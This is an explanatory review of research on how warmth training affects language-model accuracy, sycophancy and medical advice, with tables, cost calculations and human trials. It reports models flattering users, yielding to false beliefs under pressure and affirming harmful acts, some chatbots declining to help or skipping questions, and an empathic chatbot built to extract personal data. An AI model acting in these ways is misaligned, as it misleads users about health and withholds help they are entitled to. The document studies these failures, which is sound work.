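Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They sorted the conversations into six types, including factual questions, requests for advice and creative writing, and sampled equally from each to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then instructed GPT-4o to make every reply warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, but a sample that small could easily miss a fault affecting one reply in 50.

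They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the rewritten conversations. The Llama models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. To measure warmth, they used software that estimates how much more likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each model after two passes with its original version. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

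The researchers then gave both versions of each model four tests with free-text answers. For the medical test, they turned exam questions about a patient into questions about a relative, such as "my brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 points |
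| TruthfulQA | Common false beliefs | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 points |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', after adjustment for differences between models and tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. That is more than the average increase on any of the four tests, so it presumably describes particular models or conditions.

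The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the team's own summary, gives a medical example. Most models will respond that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief. The warmer model's answer avoids telling the user that the idea is wrong, though it offers no sympathy and barely sounds caring. Someone with chest pain could lose time by trying the technique.

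The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference. When the user showed deference or admiration towards the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Patients with a worrying symptom are more likely to sound sad than admiring, so the average for plain questions may understate the problem for them.

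In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France was London. Both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 points when the question contained neither a belief nor an emotion. So only about 4 of the 11 points seem to come from the warm models' greater tendency to agree with the user, since the rest appeared even when the user had stated no belief.

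### Four checks on the result

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the problem.

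Differences in answer length explained little of the increase in errors. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with the original models' 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. After adjustment for length, warmth training still raised errors by 7.0 points.

The most informative check was training models in the opposite direction. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. The cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

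That argument has a weakness. Cold training teaches a model to be direct and concise, which might improve its answers to factual questions and hide some of the damage done by fine-tuning itself. Llama 70B did become slightly more accurate after cold training.

Finally, the researchers told three of the original models to be warm instead of training them to be. This also tended to lower accuracy, but less than training did and less consistently. Accuracy fell most when the user stated a false belief, by as much as 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B.

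### Training without a change of tone

In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the Nature paper lacked an essential comparison. Its warm models had learned a new tone, but they had also been trained on long, varied chats and then tested on single factual questions. Training on material unlike the test can make a model do worse on it, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Separating this effect from the effect of tone requires training a model on the same conversations with the replies unchanged.

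Shi and colleagues rebuilt the collection on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies. The second had only warm replies, following the instructions from the Nature paper. The third matched the tone to the request: direct for facts and mathematics, firm for questionable claims, professional for medicine and other serious subjects, and warm for personal troubles. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version and gave the resulting models 11 tests totalling 6,716 questions.

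The table shows the percentage of medical questions each model got right. MedQA was multiple-choice here. In the other test, Medical-o1, the models reasoned in their own words and GPT-4o marked the final answer.

| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| Qwen3 8B, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
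| DeepSeek-R1 8B, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Medical-o1 | 43 | 42 | 41 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B, Medical-o1 | 49 | 37 | 35 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Medical-o1 | 47 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

Training on the original replies lowered all six scores, and training on warm replies lowered them by almost the same amount. The three models' average MedQA score fell from 64.3% to 59.3% with the original replies and to 59.0% with the warm ones. If warmth had caused most of the loss, the warm models should have scored clearly lower than the models trained on the original replies.

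The pattern was similar on the other tests. Training on the original replies lowered 27 of the 33 scores, and training on warm replies lowered 26. Excluding the empathy test, the warm version scored higher than the original-reply version in 16 of 30 comparisons and lower in 11. DeepSeek's model accounts for much of this, because the original replies harmed it most. Its mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones.

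With 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two versions of a model is about ±6 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same questions. Qwen's fall from 66% to 63% on MedQA could therefore be chance, and the further one-point fall with warm replies almost certainly could be. The evidence against warmth as the main cause is that the warm models did no worse overall across the whole set of results.

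Matching the tone to the task harmed performance less than uniform warmth did on several tests. On MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, Llama scored 70% with the matched tone and 42% with uniform warmth. Qwen got 91% of the mathematics problems right with the matched tone and 80% with uniform warmth. But DeepSeek's model scored lower on general knowledge with the matched tone (37%) than with uniform warmth (44%). The matched tone also lowered all three models' empathy scores, while uniform warmth raised them.

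Shi and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller set of 4,803 examples, most of them closer to the tests, and this did far less harm. With warm replies, Llama's MedQA score stayed at 59%, Qwen's rose from 66% to 68% and DeepSeek's fell from 68% to 66%. The set included 500 questions from MedQA's own practice material, so the models had practised on similar questions. The results support the view that the choice of training data matters, but they do not show that warmth is harmless, because the practice could have offset a loss. The researchers did not train the models on the same smaller set without changing the tone.

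In the smaller set, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores on MASK, an honesty test, by 9 to 23 points. The matched tone lowered two models' scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third's by 20. Both versions used the same questions, so a mismatch between chats and tests cannot easily explain the difference. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its findings. In the text, the researchers conclude that both the training conversations and the choice of tone contributed to the losses.

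### Why the two controls disagree

Fine-tuning without added warmth did little harm in one paper and considerable harm in the other. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Replies rewritten to be cold | Original replies |
| Conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Models given the control | Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
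| MedQA answers | In the model's own words | Multiple-choice |
| Effect of the control on accuracy | Little change or some gain | Mostly losses |

No model had both controls. The only model in both papers was Llama 8B, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it. It was also the only model in their experiment whose general knowledge clearly declined. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the training makes them warm. This would fit both papers' results, but neither team tested it.

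The amount of training could also matter. Each of the 8-billion-parameter models in the October paper processed about five times as many conversations as the models in the Nature paper. Their learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, was twice that of the Nature paper's open models. Heavier training can make a model lose more of what it learned earlier, whatever the tone of the replies.

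The controls also differ in that the cold replies had been rewritten, like the warm ones, while the original replies had not. The originals came from early versions of ChatGPT, so training Qwen3 on them taught a newer model to imitate an older one. Rewriting could have removed some of their faults. If so, comparing the original and warm replies would understate the harm from warmth.

The form of the test may be the most important difference. In the Nature paper, warmth training did not lower most models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it raised errors when models answered in their own words. The October paper's multiple-choice version of MedQA could have missed the same problem. Its Medical-o1 results partly reduce this concern, because the models wrote out their reasoning and the warm versions scored at most 2 points below those trained on the original replies.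 But neither medical test included users suggesting wrong answers, and in the Nature paper such suggestions widened the gap between the warm and original models.

Distribution shift cannot explain how warm instructions affect accuracy, because the models are not retrained. Shi and colleagues tested Llama 8B and GPT-4o-mini with instructions that ranged from plain to deeply compassionate, and with the warm instructions from the Nature paper. The table shows the percentage of medical questions that the models got right.

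| Instructions | Llama, MedQA | Llama, Medical-o1 | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | GPT-4o-mini, Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 55.0 | 43.4 | 75.6 | 60.9 |
| Caring | 53.0 | 39.6 | 75.2 | 63.6 |
| Deeply compassionate | 51.6 | 33.7 | 74.4 | 62.1 |
| Warm instructions from the Nature paper | 42.6 | 21.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 |

The Nature paper's instructions halved Llama's score on Medical-o1 but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's. This is the best evidence in the October paper that warmth can harm medical answers, at least from a small model. But warmth may not be the only cause, since the same instructions raised Llama's score in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%. The researchers suggest that the long, detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning on those problems. A long prompt could also have distracted it from the medical questions.

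The two papers also differ on the effect of emotion. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 100 of the Medical-o1 questions. The untrained Llama's score fell from 43% to 29%, sometimes because it directed the user to crisis support and never answered the question. When the emotional sentence came after the question, it scored 17%. The score of the warm version trained on the smaller set fell only from 53% to 49%. An emotional message can worsen medical answers without any warmth training, though the practice questions in the smaller training set may have made the warm version less sensitive to emotion.

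The papers disagree more about causes than consequences. Both found that small models gave more wrong answers after fine-tuning on warm versions of everyday chats. Those errors are equally dangerous to a patient whether the warmth or the chats caused them, but the cause matters to a developer trying to prevent them. Adding medical examples may help if the problem is the mismatch between everyday chats and medical questions, but if the problem is warmth, the developer has to change what the model learns about tone. Settling the question would require training large and small models on original, neutrally rewritten, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then testing them with questions that they answer in their own words.

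Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and based the reward mainly on empathy. The model became more empathetic and its general-knowledge score fell from 35% to 29%, but its MedQA score rose slightly, from 61% to 63%. They did a single run on one small model and did not train a version on a reward that ignored empathy.

### Agreement as the link between warmth and error

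Sycophancy is the most intuitive explanation for a loss of accuracy. People often soften or withhold an unwelcome truth to stay on good terms with someone, and models learn from what people write. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language therefore tends to appear alongside agreement in the training text, so that making a model warmer also makes it agree more. The human ratings that companies use to train models may also contribute, since raters may prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

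Sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more mistakes on ordinary medical questions, in which the user had stated no belief. Ibrahim and colleagues say the reason for the trade-off is still unknown.

Shi and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether warmth training makes models less accurate. In their sycophancy test, models read the user's opinions and then chose answers to questions about politics, philosophy and research. Before training, the three models disagreed with the user only 4% to 6% of the time, so they had almost no room to become more agreeable. The questions were also more about opinions than facts.

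Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, changed warmth and sycophancy more directly. They found patterns of activity inside Llama 2 7B that corresponded to each trait, then strengthened or weakened them while the model was running. Strengthening warmth raised the warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and barely changed sycophancy, which went from 85.0 to 84.5. This is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because warmth rose only slightly and sycophancy was already high. Weakening sycophancy lowered its score to 46.0 but also cut warmth to 26.5, which suggests that a developer who suppresses sycophancy may get a colder model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, however, and newer models may not share this pattern.

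*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the largest study of how sycophancy affects people. The researchers gave 11 models three sets of messages about personal matters: general requests for advice, accounts of conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

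This figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. In the Reddit conflicts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases and the human verdicts in none, so a ratio can't be calculated. On general advice, people approved of 39% of the actions, and the models' approval rate was 48 points higher. The models approved of 47% of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

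Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers, their trust in it and their willingness to use it again about 8% to 13% higher.

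This preference gives companies a commercial reason to keep models agreeable. A company that trains on users' ratings could increase sycophancy without intending to, because users give higher ratings to answers that take their side. But the experiments were about quarrels rather than illness, and they compared approval with disapproval without a neutral version, so some of the difference could come from people disliking a critical chatbot.

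One of the three experiments separated tone from agreement by having 804 people read a reply that either approved or disapproved of someone's behaviour, in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. Approval changed how far participants thought they were in the right, but style made no significant difference. A warm model could therefore mislead people mainly by agreeing with them when they are wrong, rather than through its friendly phrasing. In Kouzy and colleagues' cancer study, unsafe answers were almost three times as common when the user's view conflicted with the evidence, which shows how agreement can do harm in medicine.

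### Tests on newer models

Much of this evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced. The versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in the Nature paper date from 2024, and the models trained for the October paper were all small. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Science paper, reports tests run from March to August 2025. The newest OpenAI model in that study was GPT-5, and the only Anthropic model was Claude Sonnet 3.7.

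Newer models still give in to users who press them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in six areas of life, one of which covered health, finance and law. Another model played a user who, over five messages, repeated requests, mentioned personal experience or pushed back. A further model judged whether the replies were sycophantic and, separately, whether they acknowledged what the user had shared.

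With ordinary instructions, the models failed between 26% and 64% of the 390 scenarios that tested for sycophancy. They most often failed by dropping a well-supported position because the user insisted. About 94% of the failures appeared after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, has also found that sycophancy tends to worsen as conversations go on, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

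These failure rates are higher than one should expect in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, when possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was also one of the eight in the study. They also counted mild lapses, such as a sentence of undeserved praise, as failures, and these made up about two-thirds of the total.

The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that three of the models failed. A reply was "cold" if it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared.

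| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary instructions | Sycophantic, accuracy first | Cold, ordinary instructions | Cold, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | not given here | 26.4 | 40.0 |

Sycophancy fell and coldness rose in all eight models, though the rise in coldness was statistically significant in only five. Grok had the lowest rate of sycophancy under ordinary instructions and was by far the coldest, so products may already have some trade-off between avoiding sycophancy and staying warm. The trade-off does not seem to be fixed. A third set of instructions asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and it cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it, without making them colder. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules,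 so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

None of this shows that making a current model warmer would make its medical answers worse. Pulipaka and colleagues changed the instructions, not the training, and measured agreement rather than medical accuracy. Real products could fare better or worse than the models in the Nature paper. Ibrahim and colleagues note that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining distress, personal details and a factual question may be fairly rare. But their models were trained on everyday chats, while a company building a companion or counselling service might use more emotional ones.

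### When the advice and the reader both change

Suppose that a neutral model gives wrong advice 30% of the time and that people accept 40% of its wrong advice. Training for warmth raises the error rate by 8.6 points, the increase on MedQA, to 38.6%. It also makes people readier to agree. If the odds of accepting a wrong answer roughly double, as in Yazan and colleagues' question-answering experiment, acceptance rises from 40% to about 58%. The share of all advice that is both wrong and accepted is then

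neutral: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

warm: 0.386 × 0.58 ≈ 0.22

so followed errors rise from 12% to about 22%. The increase in wrong advice alone would have brought them to 15.4%, and the increase in acceptance alone to 17.4%. Together they add 10.4 points, more than the 8.8 points that the two separate increases add up to, because people are also readier to accept the extra errors.

One effect was measured on medical exam questions and the other on trivia, and nobody has measured both in the same people with the same model. The starting rates of 30% and 40% are assumptions. The calculation illustrates how the effects multiply and does not estimate how many patients would follow bad advice.

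Warmth could also make people less likely to reject correct advice. Suppose it raises acceptance of correct advice from 75% to 85%, roughly the rates in the same question-answering experiment. The table shows each kind of mistake as a percentage of all advice.

| | Neutral model | Only acceptance rises | Only the error rate rises | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 12.0 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 22.4 |
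| Right advice rejected | 17.5 | 10.5 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| All mistakes | 29.5 | 27.9 | 30.8 | 31.6 |

Accepting the advice more often would slightly reduce the total number of mistakes if the advice stayed the same, but the total rises once the advice also gets worse.

With a more accurate model, total mistakes would fall even if warmth made the advice worse. If the neutral model were wrong 3% of the time and warmth raised that rate in the same proportion, to about 3.9%, total mistakes would fall from about 25% to 17%, although advice that was both wrong and followed would nearly double, from 1.2% to 2.2% of all advice.

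## When a warm tone helps patients

The case for a warm tone begins in ordinary medicine, where researchers have tested whether patients do better when their doctors are kinder.

### Kinder clinicians and their patients' health

*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and Mebius, 2018) pooled seven randomised trials of empathic consultations. Empathy improved pain, anxiety and satisfaction by an average of 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen patient of a more empathic clinician would do better than a randomly chosen patient of another clinician about 55% of the time. The average is not an estimate for anxiety alone, because the trials also covered chronic pain, distress from cancer, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction with primary care (*Improving Empathy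 in Healthcare Consultations*).

Positive messages, which lead patients to expect improvement, had a larger effect. They improved psychological outcomes, mostly pain, by 0.43 standard deviations in 18 trials, and physical outcomes, such as lung function and length of hospital stay, by 0.18 in 11 trials. Eleven trials looked for harm and found none, although their margin of error allows for a rise of about 60% in the odds of an adverse effect. A doctor who has examined a patient usually has grounds for saying that a treatment should help, but a chatbot that says so after misreading the symptoms is giving false reassurance. The abstract mentions no trials of such false reassurance.

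In *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) excluded satisfaction and counted only health outcomes, such as blood pressure, weight and pain. Across 13 randomised trials, improving the relationship between patient and clinician improved these outcomes by 0.11 standard deviations. They point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is only 0.06 on the same scale. This comparison is a good reason not to dismiss small effects, but preventing a few heart attacks matters more than slightly lowering many pain scores.

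Only five of the 13 trials changed the relationship between clinician and patient without adding something else, such as leaflets or coaching. In one, researchers told the comparison group's clinicians to be less empathic and say as little as possible, and in another they told them to be controlling. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding coldness. Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot experiment is consistent with this, since nearly all the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth.

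The evidence on satisfaction is more consistent but not very rigorous. A later review covered 14 randomised trials with 1,986 patients, according to the University of Leicester, and empathy improved satisfaction in every trial. HCPLive reports that five of the trials had a high risk of bias and the other nine raised some concerns.

Surveys suggest much larger benefits than trials do. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients who gave their doctor a high score for empathy had about six times the odds of feeling better able to cope with their illness as patients who gave a low score. The figure was almost the same for telephone and face-to-face consultations. The effect Howick and colleagues found in trials, 0.18 standard deviations, corresponds to only about 1.4 times the odds of a good result. The survey figure may be higher partly because patients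 who are coping well rate their doctor more kindly.

### Trials with warm chatbots

No trial has yet shown that an AI's warm tone by itself makes patients healthier. The closest is a small trial, *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025), which assigned 60 women living in Afghanistan to three groups of 20. One group talked for an hour with GPT-4, one talked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to be a supportive listener, and one was put on a waiting list. The table shows their average scores on an anxiety and depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 42, where higher is worse.

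| Group | Before | One week after the chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

The first two changes were statistically significant. The women also rated the supportive listener higher for comfort and encouragement, but rated the two chatbots almost equally for understanding them.

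The chatbots differed in more than tone. The listener had instructions to use simple English, avoid intrusive questions and never prompt anyone to recall a trauma. When a woman said she was depressed, it offered to keep talking, while plain GPT-4 replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need". That reply is close to a refusal, which could upset someone whatever the tone. The listener group also started with the worst scores, so it had more room to improve. The two chatbots' groups differed by 5.75 points in how much they changed but by only 3.45 points in their final scores.

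Larger bodies of evidence don't isolate the effect of tone. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 18 studies in which chatbots lowered young people's anxiety, on average, by 0.37 standard deviations more than control conditions did. That effect could come from the chatbots' exercises and advice as much as from a warm tone.

One trial tried to vary empathy alone and track what people did. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of an exercise coach on GPT-4o: one told not to be empathetic, one with its ordinary manner, and one that responded to users' setbacks as a clinician might. Participants used each version in turn over six weeks. They averaged 4,741 steps a day with the unempathetic coach, 5,217 with the ordinary one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one, but the differences were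 not significant. Their intention to follow the advice rose faster over time with the most empathetic coach than with the unempathetic one, although it was slightly lower on average (4.23 out of 5 compared with 4.36).

Only 13 of the 33 people who started supplied usable data. Of the 18 who dropped out, nine did so after a conversation with the unempathetic coach and three after one with the most empathetic. This may mean that warmth encourages people to continue, but with so few dropouts, chance could easily produce that split.

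### Sound advice that people reject

Warmth could also make people more willing to accept good advice, and a study from India shows how much good advice they may reject. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, questioned 200 adults on a large campus in Bangalore in July 2024, from researchers and engineers to drivers and kitchen staff. The first 100 read pairs of WhatsApp conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, two chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One, called Verity, then recommended the treatment in medical guidelines. The other, Max, recommended what many Indian patients are used to getting: antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

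In three comparisons, participants said which chatbot's advice they would accept. Max was the more frequent choice for 54 people and Verity for 46, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference by education was much clearer, as 32 of the 50 people with a degree chose Verity more often, compared with only 14 of the 50 whose schooling had ended by grade 12.

Many participants expected a consultation to end in treatment and did not consider being told to rest to be advice. One said of Verity that "action is better than doing nothing". Others thought Max's short, firm instructions sounded like a doctor's, and one found Verity less believable because it offered the patient options. Reminders that the choice is the patient's, like those in the Belgian vaccination chatbot, could therefore make sound advice less convincing in such a setting.

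The study did not vary the chatbots' warmth, but some participants still perceived a difference. One called Max "more empathetic" and another called it "more understanding and trustworthy", although Max's and Verity's conversations differed only in minor wording and the treatment they recommended. People may find a chatbot caring because it recommends what they hoped for. If so, part of any correlation between perceived warmth and acceptance arises because people who like the advice then see the chatbot as warmer. A chatbot trained to maximise its warmth ratings might then learn to recommend antibiotics because patients want them.

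The second 100 participants compared Max with a chatbot called Clarity, which gave Verity's advice plus a sentence about the treatment people might expect. For the cold, Clarity explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. Of these participants, 85 chose Clarity. People with less education were still more likely to choose Max, and some found the explanation unnecessary because their own doctors never had time for one. The added sentence contained no sympathy, so people can accept unwelcome advice without a warmer tone. Nobody has tested whether sympathy would work as well.

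Raghunath and colleagues approached people on a single campus, and nobody was ill or had to take the medicine they chose. Their results may not hold in rural India, or in countries where patients expect fewer prescriptions.

### What people tell a caring chatbot

A warm tone may also improve the advice itself by encouraging people to say more. In Bean and colleagues' trial, users often left out important details. Someone who doesn't mention taking warfarin may get unsafe advice about ibuprofen, and someone too embarrassed to mention a discharge may get a wrong answer about a rash.

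Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma. They opened up because they felt that it understood their situation and did not judge them, though they did not believe it cared about them and nearly all described its empathy as a simulation. One man thought he could tell ChatGPT more than he would tell a person because he would not feel embarrassed in front of a program.

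Most of the 21 participants took no steps to protect their privacy. A few assumed that a company offering an empathic chatbot would also guard their information more carefully, which does not follow. Another noted that the law requires health professionals to keep information safe, but he had no idea who might see what he typed. Some of the extra details are also not useful. A chatbot needs the detail about the warfarin to answer well, but not the name of the user's employer.

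Sympathy sometimes had the opposite effect. A few people felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to their frustration without fixing the mistake that had caused it, and one became less open as a result. In the Belgian vaccination experiment, empathic phrases also did harm when the chatbot kept failing to answer.

These are people's own accounts, and Cao and colleagues interviewed only users who had already found a chatbot empathic. An experiment gives weaker support. *Health Inquiry with AI* analysed what 48 people in China typed to chatbots with and without empathic wording. The empathic wording lengthened their replies by five or six Chinese characters, but it did not significantly increase how often they asked questions or volunteered information. The topic mattered more than the wording, with people volunteering the most information when the scenario concerned mental health. However,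 they were playing invented patients and had little private information of their own to reveal.

The risk to privacy is greater if the chatbot's operator wants the information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 502 people. Chatbots built to collect personal data obtained more of it than ordinary ones, and those with an empathic style did so while causing little alarm.

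### When the benefits outweigh the followed errors

Whether warmth does net good depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In the invented example of 100 pieces of advice, people follow 5 wrong answers and reject 27 right ones when the tone is neutral, and follow 7 and reject 18 when it is warm. Let f be the cost of following a wrong answer and r the cost of rejecting a right one. The total costs are

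neutral: 5f + 27r

warm: 7f + 18r

The warm tone does more harm when 7f + 18r is greater than 5f + 27r, which simplifies to

2f > 9r, or f / r > 4.5

The warm tone leads patients to follow two more wrong answers and reject nine fewer right ones. It does net harm if following a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The acceptance rates behind the 4.5 figure are invented, but the rough rates from Yazan and colleagues' question-answering experiment give a similar threshold of about 5 for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

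For a mild rash, rejecting good advice and following bad advice both do little harm. Someone who ignores good advice about a moisturiser may itch for a few more days, and someone who tries the wrong cream may itch for a week. For chest pain, which mistake is worse depends on the chatbot's advice. Following wrong advice to stay at home or rejecting correct advice to go to hospital could mean a missed heart attack, while the opposite mistakes lead to an unnecessary trip. The table uses illustrative harm scores of 1 for an unnecessary trip and 100 for a missed heart attack. The rash scores use a much smaller unit, so their totals can't be compared with those for chest pain.

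| Problem and advice | Cost of following a wrong answer | Cost of rejecting a right answer | Total, neutral tone | Total, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rash, try a cream | 2 | 1 | 37 | 32 |
| Chest pain, stay at home | 100 | 1 | 527 | 718 |
| Chest pain, go to hospital | 1 | 100 | 2,705 | 1,807 |

So a warm tone helps when it persuades a reluctant person to call an ambulance, and does harm when it makes a frightened person more likely to believe that chest pain is nothing. This assumes that tone changes people's acceptance of advice by the same amount in each case. People may well be more cautious about chest pain, as Landrum and colleagues' participants were.

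Some of the harm falls on other people. A needless antibiotic may do little harm to a person with a cold, but overuse breeds resistant bacteria, which directly cause more than a million deaths a year worldwide, according to Raghunath and colleagues. Counting this harm raises f, so a warm tone can more easily do net harm even in a minor illness.

The calculation should also count comfort as a benefit. Only a few people follow a wrong answer, but everyone who reads a kind one may feel a little better. If that comfort is worth a tenth of r, the harm of rejecting a right answer, 100 people gain 10r in total, and the threshold rises from 4.5 to 9.5. That would not change the conclusion about telling someone with chest pain to stay at home. The trials with human clinicians make some benefit of this kind plausible, but its size for chatbots is a guess.

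The threshold also rises as models make fewer errors, because there are fewer wrong answers to follow and more right ones to reject. If p is the share of advice that is right, and the warm tone still raises acceptance of right advice by 10 points and of wrong advice by 20, then

threshold = 0.10p / (0.20(1 − p))

The threshold cost ratio is 2 for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, 4.5 at 90% and 49.5 at 99%. The cost ratio is 100 when the advice is to stay at home with chest pain, so a warm tone would do net harm even at 99% and would break even at about 99.5%. Chatbots may be that reliable on simple questions, but even the best model in the NOHARM test of clinical cases was not.

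Two things could offset this improvement. The remaining errors may be concentrated in rare and dangerous illnesses, so that each one does more harm. Training a model to be warm may also make it less accurate, which lowers the threshold. Suppose the training raises wrong answers from 10 to 12 in every 100. People then follow 8.4 wrong answers and reject 17.6 right ones, and the threshold drops from 4.5 to about 2.8. If using the wrong cream did three times as much harm as ignoring the right one, warmth would go from helping people with a rash to harming them.

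## Ways to keep a warm tone while limiting overtrust

A company worried that users will follow wrong advice could make its chatbot colder, but users would lose the comfort of a warm tone and might reject more good advice. Researchers have tested other remedies, such as having the chatbot admit doubt, adding disclaimers and prompting people to check a source. A good remedy makes people reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice. Most of these tests used answers without a warm tone, and the remedies could work better or worse with one.

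### Admitting doubt

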